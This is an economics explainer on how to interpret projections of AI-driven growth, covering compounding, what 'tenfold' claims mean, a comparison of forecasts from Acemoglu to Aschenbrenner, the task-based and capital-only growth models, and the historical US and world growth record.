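# How to judge how extreme projected AI-driven economic growth would be

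## What does it mean to say that AI would multiply economic growth?

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for more than a century. Economists, forecasters and AI companies have published estimates of how much artificial intelligence could raise that rate. In the lowest estimates, AI adds about a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, while in the highest, annual growth reaches 30 percent or more.

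Whether growth of 10 percent a year is extreme depends on what it is compared with. It is five times the long-run American rate, but several East Asian economies reached it while catching up with richer countries. If it continued for 25 years, it would make a country almost eleven times as rich. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is real, but some of it comes from people using the same words for different quantities.

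### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. If a miller sells flour to a baker for $40 and the baker sells the bread for $100, GDP rises by $100, not $140. GDP divided by population is output per person, or GDP per capita. The GDP of all countries combined is gross world product (GWP). The World Bank estimates GWP for 2025 at about $180 trillion, or about $22,000 per person, adjusted for price differences between countries.

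Each of these can be nominal, meaning measured in the prices of the day, or real, meaning adjusted for inflation. Suppose an island of 100 people bakes 10,000 loaves and sells them at $2 each. Its GDP is $20,000, or $200 per person. The next year it bakes 10,200 loaves and the price rises to $2.10. Nominal GDP is now $21,420, a rise of 7.1 percent, but real GDP has grown only 2 percent, because the island baked only 2 percent more bread.

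The gap between current-dollar and real growth can be just as wide in a large economy. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) estimated that in the second quarter of 2026 the US economy grew at an annual rate of 8.0 percent in current dollars and 1.5 percent in real terms. The bureau's *GDP Price Index* (2026) page now gives the real figure as 2.2 percent. Projections of AI-driven growth are almost always in real terms, so the real figure is the one to compare them with.

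### Compounding and doubling time

Growth compounds, because each year's percentage applies to a total that already contains the growth of earlier years. If output starts at Y₀ and grows at a constant annual rate g (written as a decimal, so 0.02 for 2 percent), then output after t years is

Y = Y₀ × (1 + g)^t

The doubling time T is the number of years after which (1 + g)^T equals 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

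T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 2 percent annual growth, the economy's doubling time is the natural log of 2 (0.693) divided by the natural log of 1.02 (0.0198), or 35 years. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate, which works well at low rates but not at high ones. For growth of 100 percent a year, it gives a doubling time of 0.7 years instead of one year.

| Real growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Output after 10 years (today = 1) | Output after 25 years (today = 1) |
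|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.63 | 3.39 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.59 | 10.8 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.05 | 32.9 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 706 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024 | 33.6 million |

Small differences in the left-hand column lead to much larger ones in the right-hand column. Going from 15 to 30 percent doubles the growth rate, but after 25 years it makes output about 21 times larger than it would have been at 15 percent. How long a rate lasts therefore matters as much as how high it is, and a projection that gives a rate without a duration is incomplete.

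### Three meanings of "multiply"

"AI will multiply growth by ten" most naturally means that the annual growth rate rises tenfold, for example from 2 percent to 20 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the research organisation Epoch AI, use this sense in asking whether AI could accelerate growth by an order of magnitude, or about tenfold. In their published debate, *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu similarly call growth "explosive" if it runs at ten or more times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade.

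A listener may instead hear that the economy will become ten times as large. That is a claim about output, and without a date it is hardly a claim at all, since an economy growing at an ordinary 2 percent becomes ten times as large in 116 years. To find the rate that a multiple M requires over t years, one turns the compounding formula around:

g = M^(1/t) − 1

Tenfold output in 15 years needs 10^(1/15) − 1, which is 16.6 percent a year. Tenfold output in ten years needs 25.9 percent.

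The other common phrasing, as in "a century of progress in a decade", expresses fast growth as the number of years ordinary growth would take to produce the same increase. Ten years of growth at 20 percent a year multiply output by 1.2^10, or 6.19. At 2 percent, the same increase takes ln 6.19 / ln 1.02, or about 92 years. Clancy makes this calculation in the debate and rounds it to 90, adding that ninety years of progress once took people from covered wagons to rocket ships. Fitting a full century of 2 percent growth into a decade would require growth of 21.9 percent a year.

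Over exactly ten years, the three claims imply similar annual growth rates of 20, 25.9 and 21.9 percent, which may be why people switch between them so easily. Over other periods, the claims diverge. Growth of 20 percent for a single year is ten times the ordinary growth rate, but it makes output only 1.2 times as large and equals about nine years of ordinary growth.

Compressed time is also ambiguous because the speaker may mean technology rather than output. A century's worth of scientific discoveries could arrive in ten years without a century's worth of GDP growth, so the conversion to 92 years holds only for output. Philip Trammell, who works on the economics of growth, opens an August 2026 essay with Anson Ho's remark that technological development could in principle speed up by many orders of magnitude while real GDP growth barely changed.

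A single scenario can give a figure for each of these senses. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, models the US economy up to the start of 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the last year, compared with 2 percent without AI. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) reported this as growth at more than seven times its current pace. By the start of 2030, output in this scenario is 1.4 times its mid-2026 level and 1.32 times what it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues describe the 1.6 percent gain in their modest scenario as ten extra months of ordinary growth. By the same conversion, output in the extreme scenario is about 14 years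 ahead of the path without AI.

Seven times, 1.4 times and 14 years are all correct, but readers would form very different impressions depending on which one they saw. News coverage has already made this kind of error. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives US GDP in the extreme scenario as $44.4 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices, compared with a little over $30 trillion now. After Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the figure at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok, The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* reported that AI could "nearly double" US output. Doubling it would take more than $60 trillion. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* handled the number better, explaining that it comes from a scenario rather than a prediction, and that the 32.4 percent gain is relative to an economy without AI.

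Sometimes the multiplier applies to AI's current effect on productivity, rather than to growth or output. Fortune (2026) reported a Bank of America analysis in which AI's eventual productivity boom could be ten times larger than anything now visible. The visible effect is 0.1 percent, so ten times that would be 1 percent, in a world economy growing at 3.5 percent.

### Choosing the level first

Since growth rates are so hard to picture, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), suggest that forecasters first decide how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and then derive the annual rate. Someone who expects income to double by 2041, which already sounds like a lot, is predicting growth of 4.7 percent a year. A prediction of 16.6 percent a year implies a tenfold rise by 2041 and, if the rate holds for another 15 years, a hundredfold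 rise.

They add that growth would not jump to its new rate immediately, and a slow start requires faster growth later. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent for the first five of the 15 years. Doubling income by the original date then requires growth of 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires 24.7 percent.

The exercise also exposes vague wording. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to factor "economic doublings" into their picture of the 2030s. They equate this with growth of 100 percent a year, which is right if output doubles every year. At that rate, the economy would be about a thousand times as large after a decade. Two doublings over the whole decade would also be extraordinary, but they would require growth of only 14.9 percent a year and leave the economy four times as large.

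Moll and Imas think that most people would arrive at much lower growth rates this way than if asked for a rate directly. This is a plausible guess, but the lower answers would not necessarily be better. People's sense of how rich a country could be in 2041 comes from living in economies that grow a few percent a year, and the dispute is about whether AI would end that pattern. The method is better at showing what a forecast implies than at showing that it is wrong, since a forecaster can understand the hundredfold figure and still accept it.

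### Percentage points, population and peak years

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If growth rises from 2.0 to 2.4 percent, as in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it rises by 0.4 of a percentage point, or by 20 percent of its former rate. A claim that AI will "add 20 percent to growth" could therefore mean growth of 2.4 percent or 22 percent. After 25 years, output would be 1.8 times its starting size at the first rate and 144 times at the second. Similar wording can also confuse comparisons of output levels, since an economy "200 percent as rich" has doubled, while one "200 percent richer" has tripled.

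Total output also grows faster than output per person whenever the population is growing. The exact relation is

1 + total growth = (1 + growth per person) × (1 + population growth)

though at low rates simply adding the two percentages comes close enough. Between 2000 and 2025 gross world product grew by about 3.4 percent a year and output per person by 2.2 percent, with population growth making up the difference. At such rates the choice of measure changes the result by half. At 30 percent it hardly matters, because population growth of 1 percent still leaves growth per person at 28.7 percent. The distinction matters most, then, when someone compares a projection with history, where more people accounted for much of the growth in total output. AI systems that do the work of employees would raise output without adding to the population, so nearly all of the extra growth would show up per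 person.

Forecasters measure growth in different ways. In a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. One country could pass 30 percent while the world fell far short.

Growth in a peak year can be well above the average for the years around it. The 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario applies only to the twelve months before 2030. Korinek and colleagues state it as a change in logarithms, which corresponds to 16.6 percent in the ordinary sense used in the table above, and to the doubling time of 4.5 years that Anthropic gives. Output in that scenario rises by 40 percent over the three and a half years from mid-2026, an average of about 10 percent a year. Some forecasts give both a single-year rate and a multi-year average. The AI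 2040 scenario, according to the newsletter issue *FP! Week In Review #41*, has real GDP growing by 50 percent in 2032 and by an average of 100 percent through 2037.

Shorter periods exaggerate growth even more. US statisticians usually quote quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a full year. investingLive's *US Q3 GDP (second look) +33.1% vs +33.1% expected* (2020) reported that GDP grew at an annual rate of 33.1 percent in the third quarter of 2020. GDP actually rose about 7.4 percent over those three months, as businesses reopened after the spring's pandemic shutdowns. An economy that shrinks by 10 percent has to grow by 11.1 percent to return to its earlier size. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a wager between Moll and several others on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent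 within a single year. It counts growth only from the previous peak, so that recovering from a downturn doesn't count.

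## How much growth do the projections claim?

The lowest of the well-known estimates is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 of a percentage point a year to the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with two from 2025. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will make US output 1.5 percent larger by 2035, or 0.15 of a point a year. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to growth in labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. Economists at Goldman Sachs had estimated about 1.5 points a year in 2023.

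People who work in AI tend to give far higher figures. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE, the organisation's model of AI automation, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of tasks.

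Thirty percent is also Davidson's threshold for explosive growth in gross world product, about nine times the average growth rate between 2000 and 2025. Epoch AI uses the same threshold and calls it strict. By this standard, Amodei's 10 to 15 percent would not be explosive, even if the whole world achieved it. The threshold doesn't indicate how likely explosive growth is. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate roughly even odds of it by 2100, provided that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

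In the table below, "points" are percentage points on top of the growth an economy would have had anyway. A plain percentage is the total growth rate.

| Projection | Measure | Claim | Period | Average or peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | TFP, real | 0.07 points a year | Ten years | Average |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | US GDP, real | 1.5% larger, or 0.15 points a year | To 2035 | Average |
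| OECD (2025) | Labour productivity, real | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Ten years | Average |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Labour productivity, real | 1.5 points a year | Ten years | Average |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues (2025–26) | US GDP, real | 2.5%, or 3.5% with rapid AI progress | Up to 2050 | Average |
| Moll and Imas (2026) | GDP of advanced economies, real | 4 to 5%, as a baseline | 10 to 15 years | Average |
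| Amodei (2026) | GDP; real or nominal not stated | 10 to 15% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario (2026) | US GDP, real | 15.4% | 2029 | Peak |
| Epoch AI, GATE model (2025) | Total output, real | Above 20% with 30% of tasks automated | Depends on the pace of automation | Rate at that point |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Economic growth; real or nominal not stated | 30% and beyond | Coming decade | Not stated |
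| Douglas (2026) | "Economic doublings"; real or nominal not stated | 14.9% if two in the decade, 100% if one every year | 2030s | Average |
| Davidson (2021) | Gross world product, real | Above 30% | A definition, not a forecast | Annual rate |

The low estimates look lower than they are because they leave out ordinary growth. If the American economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, Goldman's 1.5 points would bring it to 3.5 percent, provided people worked as many hours as before. Estimates of TFP gains also understate the effect on GDP, because when technology makes capital more useful, firms acquire more of it, which raises output further. In the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the gain in GDP is between two and three times the gain in TFP.

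After either correction, Acemoglu's projection would still differ from Goldman Sachs's by a factor of ten, and Goldman Sachs's would still differ greatly from Amodei's.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues tried to find out where the disagreement comes from. They ran their survey from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the respondents as 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

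The survey described three levels AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a human does today. The scenarios covered what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and the survey reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay its use.

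On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent. The AI experts gave the two scenarios a combined chance of 62 percent, almost the same as the economists did.

The median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5 percent in every group. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run, so the respondents expected only a small boost from AI. Under the rapid scenario, the economists' median rose to 3.5 percent. They thought there was an 80 percent chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1 and 7 percent. Even the top of that range is below the 10 percent that Amodei gives as a lower figure.

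The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that the extra point of growth would still make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. The economists expect strikingly little growth from such capable machines. In their written explanations, they pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants.

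Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. An economist who expects AI to surpass people at most tasks soon may therefore still doubt that growth will reach 10 percent. The economists could be wrong about this. Several doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had sustained it, but none of those economies had machines like the ones in the rapid scenario.

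### How one formula gives both small and large effects

Acemoglu's estimate rests on a simple rule. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all spending and its cost falls by 10 percent, the economy can produce about 0.1 percent more with the same resources. Adding up all the tasks that AI affects gives

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

According to *Productivity growth*, an online explainer of the dispute, Acemoglu treats roughly a fifth of American work tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that firms can profitably automate only about a quarter of those soon, which leaves about 5 percent of tasks. The more exact inputs usually quoted for his estimate are 4.6 percent of tasks and an average cost saving of 14.4 percent. Multiplying them gives 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 of a percentage point a year, which is consistent with the published result.

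The formula gives a one-time gain. Once the affected tasks have become cheaper, growth returns to its former rate unless AI improves further or spreads to more tasks. The formula is also an approximation that becomes less accurate as the cost savings get larger.

Korinek and colleagues use a version with the share of affected tasks split in two. One part is how much of people's work AI could affect, and the other is how much of that work people actually do with AI. The distinction matters because capability without use has no economic effect, as Korinek told Michigan Public. Their formula is

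TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain on each task

The 0.6 is there because workers receive about 60 percent of the economy's income, and in the model AI can change only tasks that workers do. The gain is in natural logarithms, so a gain of 0.80 means productivity on the task is 2.2 times as high.

In the modest scenario the formula gives 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.7 percent. In the extreme scenario it gives 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 14 percent. The result is twenty times as large, although only three inputs changed and none more than tripled. Competent economists can therefore reach very different results with the same method, and arguing over a single input rarely resolves much of their disagreement.

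| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
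| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, although its gain arrives by 2030 and his takes a decade. Korinek and colleagues compare the substantial scenario to the forecasts of Goldman Sachs and several other institutions, including Penn Wharton. The comparison with Penn Wharton is doubtful, because Karger and colleagues report its forecast as a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, which would put it near the modest scenario.

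All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, this last share reaches 30 percent in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show.

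In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent a year by the end. It averages about 10 percent a year over the whole period from mid-2026, and about 7.5 percent a year over the two and a half years before the final year.

Anthropic's doubling time of 4.5 years assumes continuous compounding, which treats growth as happening at every moment instead of once a year. The doubling time is then ln 2 divided by the growth rate, or 0.693 / 0.154. Annual compounding at 15 percent gives about five years. The economy doesn't double before the model stops at the start of 2030, so both figures assume that the final growth rate would continue.

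Korinek and colleagues also used their model to forecast growth from the public's expectations of AI. In August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. According to Anthropic, when the typical respondent's answers are put into the model, GDP is 10 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for a growth rate, the median answer was 2.5 percent. The two surveys were months apart and had different samples, but the contrast suggests that people who expect a lot from AI don't necessarily expect a lot of growth. They may not have worked out what their beliefs imply for growth, or the model may omit obstacles they have in mind. In the August survey, about 30 percent of respondents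 expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which scenario is unfolding, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

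### What if machines could do all the work?

The highest projections differ in assuming that machines could do everything workers do. Today, adding machines without adding workers brings less and less extra output, because someone has to operate them. If machines needed no workers, this limit would disappear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains that output then depends only on capital. That capital would include the robots and computers doing the work.

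Let K be the stock of capital, and let each unit of it produce A units of output a year, so that output is A × K. Suppose the economy saves and invests a share s of its output, while a share δ of its capital wears out every year. The capital stock then changes by s × A × K − δ × K over the year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate, which is also the growth rate of output if A stays the same:

g = s × A − δ

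With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, growth of 30 percent requires 0.30 = 0.25 × A − 0.05, so A = 1.4. The economy must therefore produce 1.4 times the value of its capital stock every year.

Today's economy is far from that. In the calibration of Korinek and colleagues, capital is worth 3.5 years of output, so A is about 0.29. At that saving rate, the formula gives growth of just over 2 percent a year, which is no faster than now, even if machines replaced every worker but produced no more per dollar of capital than the present economy. Saving more would raise growth, but only to about 24 percent a year even if the economy invested its whole output.

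Reaching 30 percent growth with ordinary saving therefore means making capital almost five times as productive. Growth of 10 percent is much easier to reach, because A would only need to be 0.6, about twice today's level. A could rise if robots worked through the night, or if computers and robots became much cheaper.

Growth also depends on how quickly capital wears out. The formula assumes that 5 percent of it wears out each year, however heavily it is used. If depreciation rose in proportion to output instead, it would always equal 17.5 percent of output, and at a 25 percent saving rate A would have to reach 4.0 for growth of 30 percent. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how fast an economy could grow with free labour and current production methods, makes a similar comparison, in which the change lowers the theoretical maximum growth rate by about nine percentage points. Actual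 depreciation probably falls somewhere between the two assumptions, since machines with moving parts wear out with use while buildings and pipelines mostly weather with age.

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that explosive growth follows almost automatically from one fragile assumption about how output responds to capital. If doubling the capital stock doubles output, growth can continue at a constant rate. If output less than doubles, growth slows, and if it more than doubles, growth accelerates without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that output would more than double, because a growing AI workforce would restore increasing returns to scale. They may be right, but the forecast depends on returns to scale that nobody has been able to observe in an economy run by machines.

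Very fast growth may not require full automation. In Epoch AI's model, growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of tasks, and the researchers were surprised to see such large effects so early. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) emphasises what slows growth. It describes the tasks in an economy as "weak links" because, if tasks complement one another, the ones that have not improved limit what the others can achieve.

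A small calculation shows how strong that limit can be. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, which means that people do not buy much more of something when it becomes cheaper. Suppose that tasks making up 30 percent of all spending became completely free. With the same total amount of labour and capital, output would rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.30)² = 2.04

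Doubling output is a very large gain, but at 20 percent growth a year it takes less than four years. After that, improving AI at the same tasks would add nothing to output. Growth could continue at 20 percent a year only if AI took over more tasks or the economy accumulated capital much faster.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory, and produce an AI-driven growth explosion themselves from a modified textbook model. Their objection concerns the next 10 to 15 years in advanced economies. For growth to exceed 10 percent in that time, they argue, five assumptions would all have to hold:

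1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research and development.

Even if the technology is ready, adoption takes time because firms have to reorganise around it and some of the necessary equipment takes years to build. The extreme scenario's rise from 1.4 to 30 percent of work in three and a half years is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence that firms would move that fast.

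The assumption about spending concerns the weak links. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods, which people value partly because another person provides them. As automated products become cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to whatever AI cannot produce, so progress in the automated part adds less to total growth.

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post in Imas's newsletter, cites an old argument by the writer Martin Ford that mass production must decline once automation takes away the incomes of the people who buy its products. In the extreme scenario, total labour income by 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Owners of capital, firms investing in new equipment, or people receiving government transfers would therefore have to buy nearly all of the additional output.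 The model does not test whether they would spend enough, because it leaves out the possibility that job losses reduce demand.

A cyberattack would have to be very costly to noticeably slow growth this fast. To reduce growth from 15 to 10 percent in a single year, it would have to eliminate more than 4 percent of that year's output. The indirect effect could be larger if the attack made firms afraid to give AI systems control of important work.

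The best reply to Moll and Imas is that not all five assumptions are necessary. The extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent growth with almost no speedup in research. AI raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent by 2030 because physical tasks still hold research back. The scenario also includes no advances in robotics and leaves 70 percent of work untouched by AI. More than one of Anthropic's reviewers thought the model underestimated how much AI could accelerate technological progress. If they are right, the same growth would require less automation.

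The assumptions are also connected. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But AI good enough to automate most office work would probably be good at research too, and high profits from automation would encourage firms to invest. The more closely the assumptions are linked in this way, the more likely they are to all hold together. More broadly, Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

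That reply works better against the claim that double-digit growth needs a technological explosion than against the claim that such growth is unlikely soon. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Since capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, the additional capital alone would cost nearly two years of the GDP the country would otherwise have had, and it would have to be in place within three and a half years. A country that saved a quarter of its output would set aside only about one year's GDP in that time, and would need most of it to replace worn-out capital. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than saving at historical rates would provide, but argue that much of it would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two.

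Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They call the uncertainty enormous and say they are not making a forecast, but Moll has bet that growth will stay below 15 percent. Their baseline is optimistic by their profession's standards, since it exceeds what the median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected even if AI surpassed people at most tasks.

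## How fast has output per person grown in the past?

Output per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, and most judgements about AI-driven growth start from this record. For most of that time the United States has been a frontier economy, one at or near the highest productivity any country had reached. Lasting growth at the frontier has to come mainly from new technology, whereas a country behind it can grow by adopting machines and methods that already work elsewhere.

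### The American trend

*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) puts growth in US output per person at 2.03 percent a year from 1870 to 2007. In 2009 prices, output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, nearly 17 times as much. Crestmont Research (2025), an investment research firm, puts growth at 1.7 percent a year for the 2010s and 1.9 percent for the 2020s so far. Extending Jones's figure to 2025 at those rates gives output per person about 20 times its 1870 level.

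Growth in output per person stayed near 2 percent a year even as the technology behind it changed. Thomas Edison was still experimenting with electric light in the 1870s. By the 1920s electricity had transformed factories and city life, yet output per person grew only 1.9 percent a year in that decade. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quotes Jones's list of technologies that arrived during those 150 years, including engines, aircraft, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Jones concludes that apparently none of them changed the country's long-run growth rate.

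Growth was above average in the postwar decades, at 2.50 percent a year from 1950 to 1973. It then slowed to 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995. The computing boom, which economists usually date from 1995 to 2004, raised it to 2.55 percent between 1995 and 2001, but it fell to 1.72 percent from 2001 to 2007.

The boom stands out more in output per hour worked. Jones's figures for private business show output per hour growing by 1.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, 3.0 percent from 1995 to 2000 and 2.7 percent from 2000 to 2007. Growth was therefore 1.2 percentage points a year faster from 1995 to 2007 than before, though computers were not the only thing that changed in those years. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI will add 1.5 points a year for a decade, which would be a somewhat stronger repeat of that boom.

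Growth varies more over single decades. In Crestmont Research's data, the slowest decade was the 1930s, at 0.2 percent a year, and the fastest was the 1940s, at 4.2 percent, largely because of the Second World War. Output per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years of the Great Depression, and much of the later growth came from putting idle workers and factories back to work. Over the two decades together, growth averaged 2.2 percent a year. The fastest decade without a world war was the 1960s, at 3.2 percent, and the slowest since the 1930s was the 2000s, at 0.9 percent.

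How steady this record looks depends on the test. *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett 1997) fitted a constant growth rate to American data for 1870 to 1929 and extended it to 1994. The projection missed actual income that year by only 10 percent. Jones's more recent figures make the fit look looser, with growth of 1.76 percent a year up to 1929 and 2.23 percent from then until 2007. If the earlier rate had continued, Americans in 2007 would have been about 30 percent poorer than they were.

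Growth was less steady in other rich countries. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that the constant trend is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole. Pritchett's figures for 17 countries that are now rich show average growth of 1.54 percent a year from 1870 to 1960, 3.19 percent from 1960 to 1980 and 1.51 percent from 1980 to 1994. Part of the faster growth in the middle period came from countries such as Japan catching up with the United States, but even Britain, which began that period among the richest, grew about twice as fast from 1960 to 1980 as in the previous ninety years.

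American output per person has also grown more slowly lately. Growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century and 1.4 percent from 2000 to 2024, according to Crestmont Research. Growth of 15 percent per person would be about six times the first rate and almost eleven times the second, so the choice of baseline affects how dramatic a projection sounds. But the lower figure reflects the 2000s and the financial crisis more than the present. *Real gross domestic product per capita*, a series in the St Louis Fed's FRED database, shows year-over-year growth of 1.6 to 2.3 percent in every quarter from the third of 2025 to the third of 2026. *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*, from the same database, gives an average of 2.0 percent for 1960 to 2025, so the usual yardstick still seems fair.

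Economists disagree about what this steady growth means for AI. Conversable Economist suggests that the United States may have needed its many major inventions to keep growing at 2 percent. AI could then be the next such invention, contributing a great deal by preventing a slowdown without making growth any faster. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, although he expects tasks that remain hard to automate to delay the gains. The trend alone doesn't show which view is right, because nobody knows how fast the United States would have grown without electricity or computers.

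### The world average

World output per person has recently grown at almost the same pace as American output. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, estimate that world output per person grew at a trend rate of 2.07 percent a year from 1950 to 2024. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the yearly values. Because all 75 years influence the slope, an unusually good or bad year at either end affects the estimate less than it would if they had compared only 1950 with 2024.

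The similarity to the American rate is partly a coincidence. The world average combines growth in the most advanced economies with rapid catch-up in some countries and stagnation in others. Of the 108 developing countries for which Pritchett had data, 11 grew by more than 4.2 percent a year between 1960 and 1990, while 16 became poorer. The average also depends on where population grows fastest. If output per person grew by 2 percent in every country but the poorest countries had the fastest-growing populations, world output per person would grow by less than 2 percent.

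O'Neill and colleagues, who argue against the pursuit of GDP growth in wealthy nations, compare their trend with several AI scenarios. The most modest uses Acemoglu's estimate and raises growth from 2.07 to 2.19 percent a year. Another spreads Goldman Sachs's estimate of a 7 percent gain in world GDP over ten years, giving growth of 2.74 percent a year for that decade. A third, based on work by Korinek and a co-author on full automation over twenty years, has growth rising to 18 percent a year by 2045. The fastest follows Aschenbrenner, with growth of 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent a year from 2028. They also plot a scenario in which AI kills everyone in 2031 and output falls to zero.

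On the historical trend, output per person in 2050 would be 1.70 times its 2024 level. Under O'Neill and colleagues' assumptions, it would be 1.75 times that level in the Acemoglu scenario and 1.82 times in the Goldman Sachs scenario. Full automation gives roughly 16 times and the Aschenbrenner scenario about 500 times. The comparison is rough because it applies Acemoglu's estimate for the United States to the whole world and treats growth in total output as growth per person. The Acemoglu scenario adds only 0.12 percentage points to annual growth, which is too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between decades, so Acemoglu's estimate could be exactly right without anyone seeing AI's effect in the growth rate.

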